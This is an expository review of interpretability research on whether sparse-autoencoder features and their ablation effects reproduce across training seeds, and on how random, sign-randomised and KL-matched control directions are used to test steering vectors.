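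Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain a rate as low as 0.25. Two directions match at the 0.7 threshold if they are within about 46 degrees of each other. If an SAE had learned 20 directions spread around the plane, at least one would almost always be that close to any given direction. The learned features probably also contained parts of other features from outside the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say their evidence supports a possible mechanism but does not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

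### When is a dictionary unique?

The artificial example also violates a standard condition for uniqueness. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states it in terms of the spark, the smallest number of dictionary directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different exact codes with at most m active features. If two such codes existed, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2m directions that adds up to zero, so the spark would be at most 2m.

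Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the artificial dictionary has a spark of at most three. With eight active features per activation, the condition requires a spark above 16.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) use a related theorem in *Position* to argue that consistent features are achievable. If two dictionaries have unique codes with k active features, and both exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations, then they must be the same apart from the order and scaling of their features.

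Real SAEs do not meet these conditions. Those in the main GPT-2 experiment explained about 89% of the variance, so their reconstructions were not exact. The theorem also relies on a set of k·C(F, k)² examples, where F is the number of features and C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For F = 16,384 and k = 64, that is about 10³⁶³ examples. A much smaller set may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

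Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders can share the same dictionary and reconstruct the activations equally accurately, yet activate different features on the same token. They also compared two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. Matched dictionary directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.81, but the Jaccard overlap between active features was only 0.40, which means the SAEs shared about 23 of the 40 features each activated per token. A study that compares only dictionary directions can therefore overstate how similar two SAEs are.

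### Does the type of SAE matter?

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features:

| SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

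They describe a trade-off in which ReLU SAEs are more stable but reconstruct activations less accurately than TopK SAEs with a similar number of active features. This trade-off does not fully explain the differences in stability, because SAEs with nearly equal accuracy also differ in stability. A ReLU SAE with 91 active features and a TopK SAE with 32 explain about the same variance, but the ReLU SAE has far fewer unstable features. JumpReLU has a similar advantage over TopK at an explained variance of 0.902.

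Song and colleagues found the opposite order on Pythia-160M, where TopK SAEs were more consistent than ReLU SAEs, with a mean matched cosine of about 0.80. Many features in their ReLU SAEs were rarely active, and these matched poorly, which lowered the average. In the TopK SAEs, too, the mean cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. The researchers had also tuned each type of SAE for the highest consistency. So ReLU's advantage is not universal, and it may depend on how many rare features the training recipe leaves.

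An SAE's features can also be less consistent between runs when its dictionary is too large. In another artificial test, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data generated from 80 true features. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 between learned and true features, but 0.77 between the features of two runs. The researchers attribute the gap to different runs learning different, equally good versions of the same true feature. Part of the gap may come from how they calculate the averages, since the first counts only the best 80 matches and the second counts all 160 features, including the surplus ones.

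### Making features return more often

The most direct remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of SAEs trained from different seeds, removed near-duplicates and used the 16,384 features most likely to reappear to start a new SAE. After about two million tokens of further training, it explained nearly as much variance as a standard SAE. An SAE built from the features least likely to reappear did much worse, even compared with one started from random weights and trained for the same amount.

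The pooled SAE scored slightly better than a standard one on automatic interpretation (0.850 against 0.818) and slightly worse on a test of whether removing features affects only the intended concept (0.090 against 0.107). During the further training, some of its features became less likely to match those of other SAEs, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction. The researchers did not report comparing two pooled SAEs built from separate sets of seeds, which would show how reproducible the whole procedure is.

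Jedryszek and Crook tried a cheaper remedy that works within a single run. They added a penalty on large weights to the training loss:

λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²).

Because they also fixed the length of each decoder direction, the penalty affected only the encoder. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live features that passed the strict matching test rose from under 2% to about 35% across three seeds. (A live feature is one whose encoder and decoder directions still have a cosine above 0.1 after training.)

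Much of the increase in the percentage of shared features, from 2% to 35%, comes from a smaller denominator. With k = 40, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive. The number of shared features may therefore have less than doubled, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699). Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a better dictionary size, but they did not compare it with an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 features. Steering with the surviving features also succeeded more often, but that test excluded many of them because they had no valid explanation.

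Nelson and colleagues changed the encoder to allow negative feature activations, so that a single direction can represent both a concept and its opposite. On Pythia-160M, this raised the overlap between active features from 0.40 to 0.63 and the mean cosine from 0.81 to 0.87. Adding a more powerful encoder and a penalty on the dictionary gave the lowest reconstruction error but reduced the overlap to 0.38. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't necessarily make features more reproducible.

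In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) dropped the encoder and solved a separate optimisation problem for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, their dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent than the average of six SAE methods, and their feature activations were 35.9% more consistent.

### More training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data it takes to recover the same features. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. The table shows how many features had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, and how many also had cosines above 0.7 in both:

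| SAE | Activations | Same partner | Also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction needed far less data. For one ReLU SAE with 16,384 features, the reconstruction score was 0.993 after 5 million activations and 0.995 after 500 million. A score of 1 means that using the reconstruction does not harm the model's predictions. That SAE had over 1,200 active features per token even with the full data, so good reconstruction was easier than it would be for a sparser one. Several other standard test scores also changed little or did not improve steadily with more data. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend checking reproducibility directly whenever a study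 makes claims about individual features.

The SAEs in this comparison probably started from the same weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs of matched features, the feature has the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). Each SAE has thousands of features in an arbitrary order, so this would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. Many features may have had the same partner only because neither copy had moved far from its starting point. The overlap could be lower with a new seed as well as less data.

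It is also unclear whether the smaller runs had fewer training steps as well as less data. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed and used each activation only once. But at 2,048 activations per batch, 5 million activations provide about 2,400 steps, while 500 million provide about 244,000. If the smaller runs stopped earlier, their features may have differed because training was incomplete.

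More data cannot resolve every disagreement between runs. Ghosh and colleagues proved that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same features as the data grow, but only if all the best solutions have the same features and training finds one of them. When several sets of axes are equally good, the first condition fails however much data there is.

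### A useful decomposition or the model's own units?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space and not a complete list of the features a model uses. On this view, we should expect two runs to divide the space differently, and each dictionary can still be useful for describing or steering the model.

The opposing view is that SAEs can, at least in principle, find the units of the model's computation. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs yield different mechanisms for the same model, they cannot both be correct. This is too strong when the SAEs only use different axes for the same subspace. East and north describe a plane as accurately as northeast and northwest. The two descriptions conflict only if each researcher claims that the model treats those particular axes as separate units.

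A control with an untrained model supports the view that stable features reflect something the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Many features from the random model still received high scores for automatic interpretation, so testing whether features reappear revealed a problem that those scores did not.

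Choi and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.90 between how consistent a dictionary was across seeds and how well it recovered the true features of artificial data. But they built those data by adding up features from a sparse dictionary, so the result doesn't show that a language model's activations have the same structure.

A feature that returns with every seed is not necessarily one of the model's units, because the dictionary size is also arbitrary. A feature in a small SAE may split into several more specific features in a larger one. All the features at each size could return in every run, so comparing seeds would not help us choose between the general feature and the specific ones.

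## Whether sparse-autoencoder edits have the same effect across seeds

A feature that reappears in a second SAE has nearly the same direction in both, but editing it may not have the same effect. Ablating feature i subtracts z_i d_i from the activation at each token, so the edit depends on where the feature is active (z_i) as well as on its direction (d_i). Suppose one SAE has a feature for rivers, and another has a feature with the same direction that is active only on European rivers. Ablating the first would change how the model processes a text about the Amazon, but ablating the second would not.

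This problem affects ablation and any edit that sets a feature to a chosen value. It doesn't affect steering that adds αd_i at every token, because that uses only the direction d_i.

### Comparing two ablations

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li measured how often matched features give the same ablation. The experiments used vision encoders, not language models. These networks turn an image into one vector per patch, and the vectors pass through layers much as tokens do. For each pair of matched features, the test has three steps:

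1. Ablate the feature at one layer and record the change δ in the encoder's output.
2. Separately, ablate its match from an SAE trained with another seed and record the change δ′.
3. Compute the output error, ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖², over 500 images that neither SAE saw in training.

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the original change. A match that changed the output in the same direction but only half as strongly would barely pass.

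Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched each feature to one in each of the other four SAEs. That gives 640 features and 2,560 pairs per setting. A match is strong if the cosine similarity is above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions.

| Encoder and layer | SAE features | Active per token | Strong matches | Pairs that passed | Features that passed into all four other SAEs |
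|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 20% | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 52% | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 79% | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. When the SAEs were trained on random noise with the same covariance as the activations, one of 5,120 pairs passed. So a lenient threshold does not explain the passes.

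Identical decoder directions do not guarantee that a pair of features will pass. As a sanity check, Li copied each SAE and shuffled its encoder weights among the features, leaving every decoder direction unchanged. None of the 640 pairs passed, even though each feature and its match had a decoder cosine of exactly 1.

The range from 12% to 70% is hard to attribute to any one cause. The SAEs at layer 6 of DINOv2 had the fewest strong matches, but they also used 552 features per token, several times as many as most of the language-model SAEs in the previous section, so layer and density changed together. Dictionary size also seems to matter. At layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed with 6,144 features, the setting Li used to develop the test, and 70% passed with half as many.

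Features also differ greatly in how reliably their ablations carry over. At layer 6, 50 of the 640 features passed with all four new SAEs, whereas fewer than one would be expected to if every feature had the same 12% chance of passing with each SAE.

### Why a high cosine is not enough

To find out whether a cheaper measurement could predict these results, Li compared the two edits at the layer where they are made. On each token, one ablation removes zd and the other removes z′d′, where d and d′ have length one and a cosine of c. The squared difference between them is

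‖z′d′ − zd‖² = z′² + z² − 2czz′.

Now sum this over all tokens and divide by Σz², the squared size of the original edit. Let r = √(Σz′²/Σz²), which compares the overall strength of the two features, and let ρ = Σzz′/√(Σz² Σz′²), the cosine between their activations across tokens. The layer error is then

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Suppose the two features are equally strong (r = 1), their directions have a cosine of 0.95 and their activations have a cosine of 0.90. The error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.29, which is above 0.25, so the pair fails even though both cosines are high.

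This pair would fail at any strength, because the error is smallest at r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)², or 0.27 here. A pair can stay within the 0.25 bound only if cρ is at least 0.87. At the usual matching threshold, c = 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 even if the two features' activations match perfectly. Many features that count as shared by their directions would therefore fail this test. The 0.25 bound is a choice, but doubling it to 0.5 raised the share of passing pairs only from 12% to 16% for DINOv2 at layer 6.

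The layer error predicted the result of the output test well. With the same bound of 0.25, it was wrong on 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines was wrong on 57 to 86, and it reached that accuracy only when it required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96. Li added the layer error after seeing the main results, but it also predicted better than the cosines on new images and on a new sample of features.

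Agreement at the edited layer still does not guarantee agreement at the output, because later layers can amplify a small difference. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on images not used to select it. The layer error is much faster to compute, however. Excluding the steps that both measurements share, it took 0.010 seconds per pair at layer 6 of DINOv2, compared with 1.081 for the output test. At layer 11 of SigLIP, where only one layer follows the edit, the times were 0.008 and 0.136 seconds. It therefore makes sense to screen pairs with the layer error and run the output test on the edits that matter.

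### Split features and rotated axes

A feature with no good match may have been split into several features in the second SAE. To test this, Li replaced the match with a weighted sum of all the second SAE's feature contributions, fitted to reproduce the original feature's contribution. This barely helped, as at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weak matches in each setting passed. Splitting into features whose contributions add up to the original is therefore not the main reason for the failures.

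The result doesn't rule out the other explanation from the previous section, that two SAEs describe the same subspace with different axes. For example, one SAE might have features pointing east and north in a plane, while the other has features pointing northeast and northwest. If an activation has components a and b along east and north, ablating the east feature removes (a, 0). The northeast and northwest features contribute (a + b)/2 × (1, 1) and (b − a)/2 × (−1, 1). Weighting these contributions can scale each one along its own diagonal but can't turn it off that diagonal. If a and b vary equally and independently, the best weights are one half each, and they remove (a/2, b/2). The error is 0.5, so the pair fails.

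Ablating both features in each SAE would still be the same edit, but Li's experiment did not compare groups of features from one SAE with groups from another.

### Does the effect depend on the type of SAE?

For language models, the available evidence mostly compares types of SAE rather than seeds. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.9 million features from six models and three SAE families. It focused on features that respond to one word and its variants, because the expected effect of ablating them is obvious. For example, ablating the "river" feature should lower the logit of "river".

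In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE family and layer, ablating single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating other features of similar strength. The researchers chose the single-token features for their similarity to a token's embedding, which could explain some of the effect. As a further control, they compared these features with others that were also similar to embeddings, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

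Effects beyond the token's own logit varied more. The researchers checked whether ablation at one layer significantly changed how strongly later layers represented the token. They also measured what they call recovery, which is how often the token's rank at the edited layer stayed within twice its original value.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a lower logit | Layers with later effects | Recovery |
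|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

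Cho and colleagues conclude that results vary more between SAE families than between model sizes within a family. But the largest contrast, between LlamaScope and the others, also compares different models, because no model in the table has both LlamaScope and another family. The name "recovery" is misleading because it is measured at the edited layer, before any later layer could compensate. A high value may only mean that the ablation had little effect on the token's rank.

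The researchers' estimate that single-token features are 46 times as common in GemmaScope as in LlamaScope is also questionable. It relies on activation patterns, and they note that converting the LlamaScope SAEs changed those patterns.

The two Gemma models that appear twice give a fairer comparison. On Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK features lowered the logit at twice as many layers as GemmaScope features. They also had larger effects on later layers when the researchers compared 627 pairs of features for the same tokens. Cho and colleagues suspect that GemmaScope's weaker effects come from parts of the training recipe other than its JumpReLU activation function, such as the data or the dictionary size. In a comparison of 142 features where only the activation function differed, JumpReLU features had larger effects than TopK features.

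Another experiment holds more constant. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each of four tasks, they found the features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and ablated them together. The table shows accuracy on questions that the unedited model answered correctly, with the number of ablated features in brackets:

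| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy what followed a word pattern | 95.7% (5) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
| Give the label for certain words | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| Apply a made-up rule | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Translate a word | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. Ablating equally many random features with similar activations left average accuracy between 92% and 99%, so all the selected sets mattered. But the same selection rule, applied to the same layer, found sets with very different effects. A researcher with only the ReLU SAE might conclude that the model's copying barely depends on the features active during the task.

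Neither study retrained an SAE with a second seed, so part of each difference could be run-to-run variance. Such variance is a less likely explanation for a gap that recurs over many layers, as on Gemma-3-1B, than for a gap between single SAEs.

### One feature in many contexts

Even within one SAE, ablating the same feature can have different effects on different prompts. Hoang and colleagues ablated each feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded the resulting change in all the logits. They measured how well these changes agreed in direction by averaging the cosine between the changes from pairs of contexts.

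Few features changed the logits in one consistent direction. Among those selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in, only 25 of the 10,632 with enough measurable effects to analyse did so. Up to about a third, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, such as lying in a few dimensions. Of the 239 selections for the four tasks in the table, three had a consistent direction, and most of the others showed no clear pattern of any kind.

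A feature can have the same function across prompts but different effects on the logits. If it helps the model copy a word, ablating it lowers the logit of "apple" in one prompt and of "car" in another. The ablation always removes a vector in the same direction, but later layers combine that vector with different contexts.

Cross-seed tests have to compare two ablations on the same inputs, as Li's test does. Two features could have the same average effect on the logits but different effects on most prompts. If a second laboratory uses other prompts, its ablation may appear to have a different effect even with an identical SAE.

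### Features that return without a detectable effect

A feature can appear with every seed and still have no detectable role in the behaviour under study. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo trained crosscoders on Qwen3-4B and a version of it fine-tuned on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Crosscoders resemble SAEs but learn one dictionary for the activations of two models. Features that belong mainly to one of the two models are candidates for explaining what the fine-tuning changed.

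These features passed a check for reproducibility across seeds. But in paired tests on 100 problems, ablating them had no detectable task-specific effect compared with ablating random features of similar magnitude. The tests could have missed a small effect. If the two ablations gave different results on 10 of the 100 problems, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 3 points, so the tests would often miss an effect of less than 6 points.

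Their controls give a stronger reason for doubt. None of the 12 crosscoders found model-specific features when both sides received identical activations from the base model. When the two sides received the base model's activations on different halves of the data, the crosscoders found 50 to 200 times as many of these features as in the real comparison, and they were about as stable across seeds. These features could not reflect fine-tuning because only one model was involved, so a systematic difference between the two sets of activations is enough to produce reproducible features.

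SAE features can also match almost perfectly in direction and still have no effect when ablated. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network whose true features are known, and matched each true feature to the closest SAE direction. This compares SAE features with the true features, not with those from another seed. In the better of two SAEs, all 22 true features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.90. Yet two of the matches, with cosines above 0.999, were never active when the true feature was present, so ablating them did nothing.

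In both cases, the toy network represented two true features as opposite directions. The SAE learned one direction for the pair, and since its activations cannot be negative, it responded to only one of the two. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, so it counted both features as learned. Steering with a negative coefficient did produce the other feature. The same mistake is possible in comparisons between seeds, because Jedryszek and Crook also ignore the sign when they match features.

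Bal's headline claim that up to 77% of well-matched features in a worse SAE had no effect is wrong. The 77% is 17 of all 22 matches, and only one of those 17 had a cosine above 0.90. In a rerun, 18 features were well matched and three of them were inactive. Bal attributes the changed counts to a switch to deterministic computation, but something other than rounding probably changed, because the share of well-matched features in the worse SAE rose from 11% to 82%, while the standard deviation across three seeds had been only 6 points.

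An audit of a published GPT-2 SAE with the same tool is too small to show how common the problem is in language models. Only seven of the 83 concepts passed a looser matching threshold, and one of those seven had an inactive match.

### Do more stable dictionaries steer better?

Jedryszek and Crook's weight penalty raised the share of features that recur across seeds, and steering also seemed to improve. They sampled 300 live features from an SAE trained with the penalty and 300 from one trained without it, then steered three prompts with each feature that had a valid explanation. A language model judged whether each text had moved towards the explained concept. Steering succeeded in 13.0% of texts (72 of 555) with the penalty and 6.3% (57 of 900) without it.

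Most of this improvement depends on leaving out features without valid explanations. All 300 features from the ordinary SAE had valid explanations, but only 185 from the penalised one did. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 72 of 900, or 8.0%. The gap is then 1.7 points, or about 1.4 standard errors, even if the three texts from each feature are treated as independent. Leaving these features out is reasonable for someone who would steer only with explained features, but it does not show that a typical surviving feature steers better.

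The experiment also compares whole dictionaries, whereas a test of whether recurring features steer better would compare recurring and non-recurring features from the same SAE.

### The test that language models still need

Stability across seeds and causal relevance need separate tests. The crosscoder features were stable across seeds but showed no sign of causal relevance. Hoang and colleagues found features with large effects, but they never retrained their SAEs to check whether those features were stable. In the masking experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, removing stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions more, on average, than removing less stable ones. This links the two properties, but the experiment did not compare an edit in one SAE with its counterpart in another.

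None of these language-model experiments ablates a feature, separately ablates its match from another seed, and compares the two effects prompt by prompt. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 benchmark that evaluates matches between seeds by their ablation effects and by substituting one feature for the other, so part of this comparison may already have been done.

A full test would also repeat the choice of feature, because researchers usually search a dictionary for a feature that seems to control a behaviour, such as refusal, and then report what happens when they edit it. They would need to train several SAEs on the same layer with different seeds and run that search separately in each. They would then edit the selected features and the matches of the original feature on new prompts, and compare the effects on the logits and the behaviour. If the matches failed but every search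 found some feature that controlled refusal equally well, the claim that the layer contains a way to control refusal would still hold after retraining, but the claim about one particular feature would not.

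## Random and shuffled directions as controls

Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction changes what it writes. If steering with a vector v reduces refusals, part of the reduction may therefore come from disturbing the model in general. To measure that part, researchers replace v with a control direction that should carry no information about the behaviour, steer by the same amount, and compare the two effects. The result depends on how they choose the control directions and how they define "the same amount".

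### Types of control direction

The most common control is a random vector, made by drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescaling the result to the length of v. In d dimensions, the cosine between such a vector and v averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For Qwen3-4B, which has 2,560 dimensions, that is 0.02. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the same spread in the cosines between its random vectors and a direction for declining to answer. This control therefore compares v only with directions almost perpendicular to it.

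Shuffling the labels keeps the prompts and the formula but breaks their link with the behaviour. The researcher reassigns "positive" and "negative" at random before computing the difference in means. If the prompts come in pairs, swapping the labels within a pair reverses the sign of its difference d_i, so the control is

w = (1/n) Σ ε_i d_i, where each ε_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

This version is also called sign randomisation. Unlike a random vector, w is built from differences that occur in the model's own activations.

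Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Some researchers therefore match controls by off-target KL divergence, the average change in the model's next-token probabilities on prompts unrelated to the behaviour:

κ = E_x[Σ_t p(t | x) log(p(t | x) / p_v(t | x))].

Here x is an unrelated prompt, t runs over the possible next tokens, and p and p_v are the probabilities without and with steering. The researcher adjusts each control's coefficient until the control has the same κ as the real vector.

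Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, explain the advantage for small pushes. With coefficient c, κ is about ½c²vᵀFv, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. The behaviour score s changes by about c(v·∇s). Solving the first expression for c gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv).

Directions compared at the same κ cause the same amount of general disturbance, so they differ only in how much they change the behaviour. The disturbance is matched only for the kind of unrelated prompts used to measure κ.

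### Averages near zero

Raj compared real steering vectors with three kinds of control at the 109 non-zero settings frozen before the final test. Each setting had 20 random vectors of the same length as the real one, 20 sign-randomised vectors, and 20 attempts to match a random vector to the real one's off-target KL within 10%. Off-target KL was measured on 48 prompts from the other six behaviours, and 94.7% of the attempts succeeded. The real vectors had a mean held-out gain of 0.124, with a 95% interval of 0.105 to 0.144.

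| Control | Mean gain | Settings where the real vector beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, matched length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Sign-randomised | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, matched off-target KL | 0.003 | 84% |

The near-zero averages are weaker evidence than they seem. If a control vector raises the score by 0.1, its negative should lower it by about 0.1, and the two are equally likely to be drawn. The average will therefore be close to zero even if every draw has a large effect.

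The last column is more informative because it accounts for how much the controls' effects vary. With 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile usually falls between the two largest effects. A vector with no special effect would therefore exceed it about 5% to 10% of the time, so 72% is far above chance. But against sign-randomised controls on Llama 3.1 8B, the share was only 53%. In the other 15 of the 32 settings, at least one control did about as well as the real vector or better.

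### How many draws?

Suppose that v is no different from the controls, so that it might as well be another draw. Among v and B controls, each is then equally likely to have the largest effect, and v comes first with probability 1/(B + 1). If b controls do at least as well as v, the one-sided p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

With a single control draw, the p-value can't be lower than 0.5. The lowest possible p-value is 0.05 with 19 draws, 0.048 with 20, and 0.025 with 39. Raj's 20 draws are therefore too few to test a single setting at the 2.5% level that the 97.5th percentile suggests, and Raj treats the comparison as descriptive.

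Using b/B instead gives p = 0 when no control matches the real vector. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this happens with probability 1/(B + 1) even when there is no effect. A researcher who tested 16,384 SAE features against 100 controls each would expect about 160 zeros by chance. Correcting for the number of tests would not remove them, because multiplying zero by the number of tests still gives zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) states the assumptions behind the correct formula and proves it. If the researcher includes the real labelling among the draws, the formula becomes the share of draws that do at least as well as the real labelling.

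Testing many settings requires many more draws. With a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, none of Raj's 109 settings could reach significance at the 5% level with fewer than 2,179 draws. Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws for each of three types of control and a threshold of 0.01. The smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no result could have passed. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, report a similar problem in an analysis of predictors. Their 10,000 resamples allowed p-values down to 0.0001, but correcting for 1,300 tests required a value below 0.00004.

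### When controls resemble the real direction

Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy with a difference-in-means vector at layer 28. On 128 examples, the vector raised the logit difference between two answers by 4.23. They compared it with 960 controls, 320 of each of three types, all with an off-target KL between 0.09 and 0.11. One type consisted of random combinations of the activations' first eight principal components.

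| Control | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | Cosine of 0.5 or more | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the main PCA axes | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

A quarter of the sign-randomised vectors were substantially aligned with the real vector they were meant to be compared against. All four that outperformed the real vector had cosines above 0.80 with it. Across the sign-randomised vectors, the rank correlation between this cosine and the effect was 0.94.

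To see why the alignment remains, let u be the unit vector along the real direction. Randomising the signs makes the component of w along u zero on average, but it also makes w short, and rescaling w enlarges whatever component is left. That component has a standard deviation of rms(d_i·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs, and the length of w is about rms(‖d_i‖)/√n. The √n cancels in the ratio, so the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

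A = rms(d_i·u) / rms(‖d_i‖).

Adding more pairs doesn't reduce A. A is large when the individual differences d_i point the same way, which is also when steering tends to work best. If all the d_i are identical, almost every control becomes v or −v after rescaling. Even a perfect steering vector would then fail the test, because about half of its controls would be copies of it.

Luo and colleagues calculated A for 21 combinations of model, layer and prompt set, all from two related series of Qwen models. A predicted the simulated spread of cosines well, with a correlation of 0.98, and the spread was never below 0.44. They recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines with any control of this type. Doing so takes no extra model runs.

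The same alignment may explain why Raj's real vectors beat the sign-randomised controls less often than they beat the other controls. Raj rescaled the sign-randomised controls too. In the Qwen3-14B experiment, about 5% of the sign-randomised draws had a cosine of at least 0.9, so a set of 20 would contain one on average. Raj doesn't report the cosines needed to check this explanation.

### Effect and alignment

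Luo and colleagues also grouped all 960 controls by their cosine with the real vector:

| Mean cosine | Effect, relative to the real vector |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Directions perpendicular to the real vector still produced 29% of its effect. Chance alignment can't explain this, because positive and negative cosines would cancel. At this strength, steering in most directions seems to raise the score, perhaps because any disturbance weakens the model's tendency to agree with the user. But reversing the real vector changed the score by −3.90, so its effect came mostly from its direction.

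The effect rises steeply up to a cosine of about 0.3 and then levels off. This suggests that two laboratories could find vectors with a cosine of only 0.5 and still measure nearly the same effect. But most controls with intermediate cosines were PCA or sign-randomised directions, along which the activations vary a lot. An arbitrary direction with the same cosine might have a weaker effect. The data also cover only one behaviour at one layer of one model.

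### Mixed verdicts

Luo and colleagues specified in advance that, to pass their full test, a vector had to beat all three types of control on two measures, its average effect and its effect on the examples where it worked worst. The anti-sycophancy vector passed on average effect against random and PCA controls, with a corrected p-value of 0.009, but failed the full test. Against sign-randomised controls, the p-value for its average effect was 5/321, or 0.016, which missed the threshold of 0.01 but would have passed at the more usual 0.05. On the worst examples, it failed against all three types. Luo and colleagues had not established how large an effect this second measure could detect, so they treat the result as a failure to demonstrate specificity, not as evidence against it.

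A vector for switching from English to French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and one for removing toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. These three results all failed a further check that allowed for small departures from the randomisation assumption.

Other tests measured whether the anti-sycophancy effect carried over to new material. With vectors rebuilt from new factual claims, the logit difference changed as intended in Qwen but not in DeepSeek or Gemma-3-27B. The share of correct answers did not reliably improve in any of the three models.

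In the most revealing test, Luo and colleagues paired prompts in which the user was wrong about a fact with prompts in which the user was right about it. They tested Qwen and DeepSeek with two scoring methods each. Steering raised the score for correcting mistaken users in all four cases, but in three of them it also lowered the score when the user was right. A vector that makes a model contradict people whether or not they are right would have this effect. It could still beat every random control, because contradicting people is also a specific behaviour.

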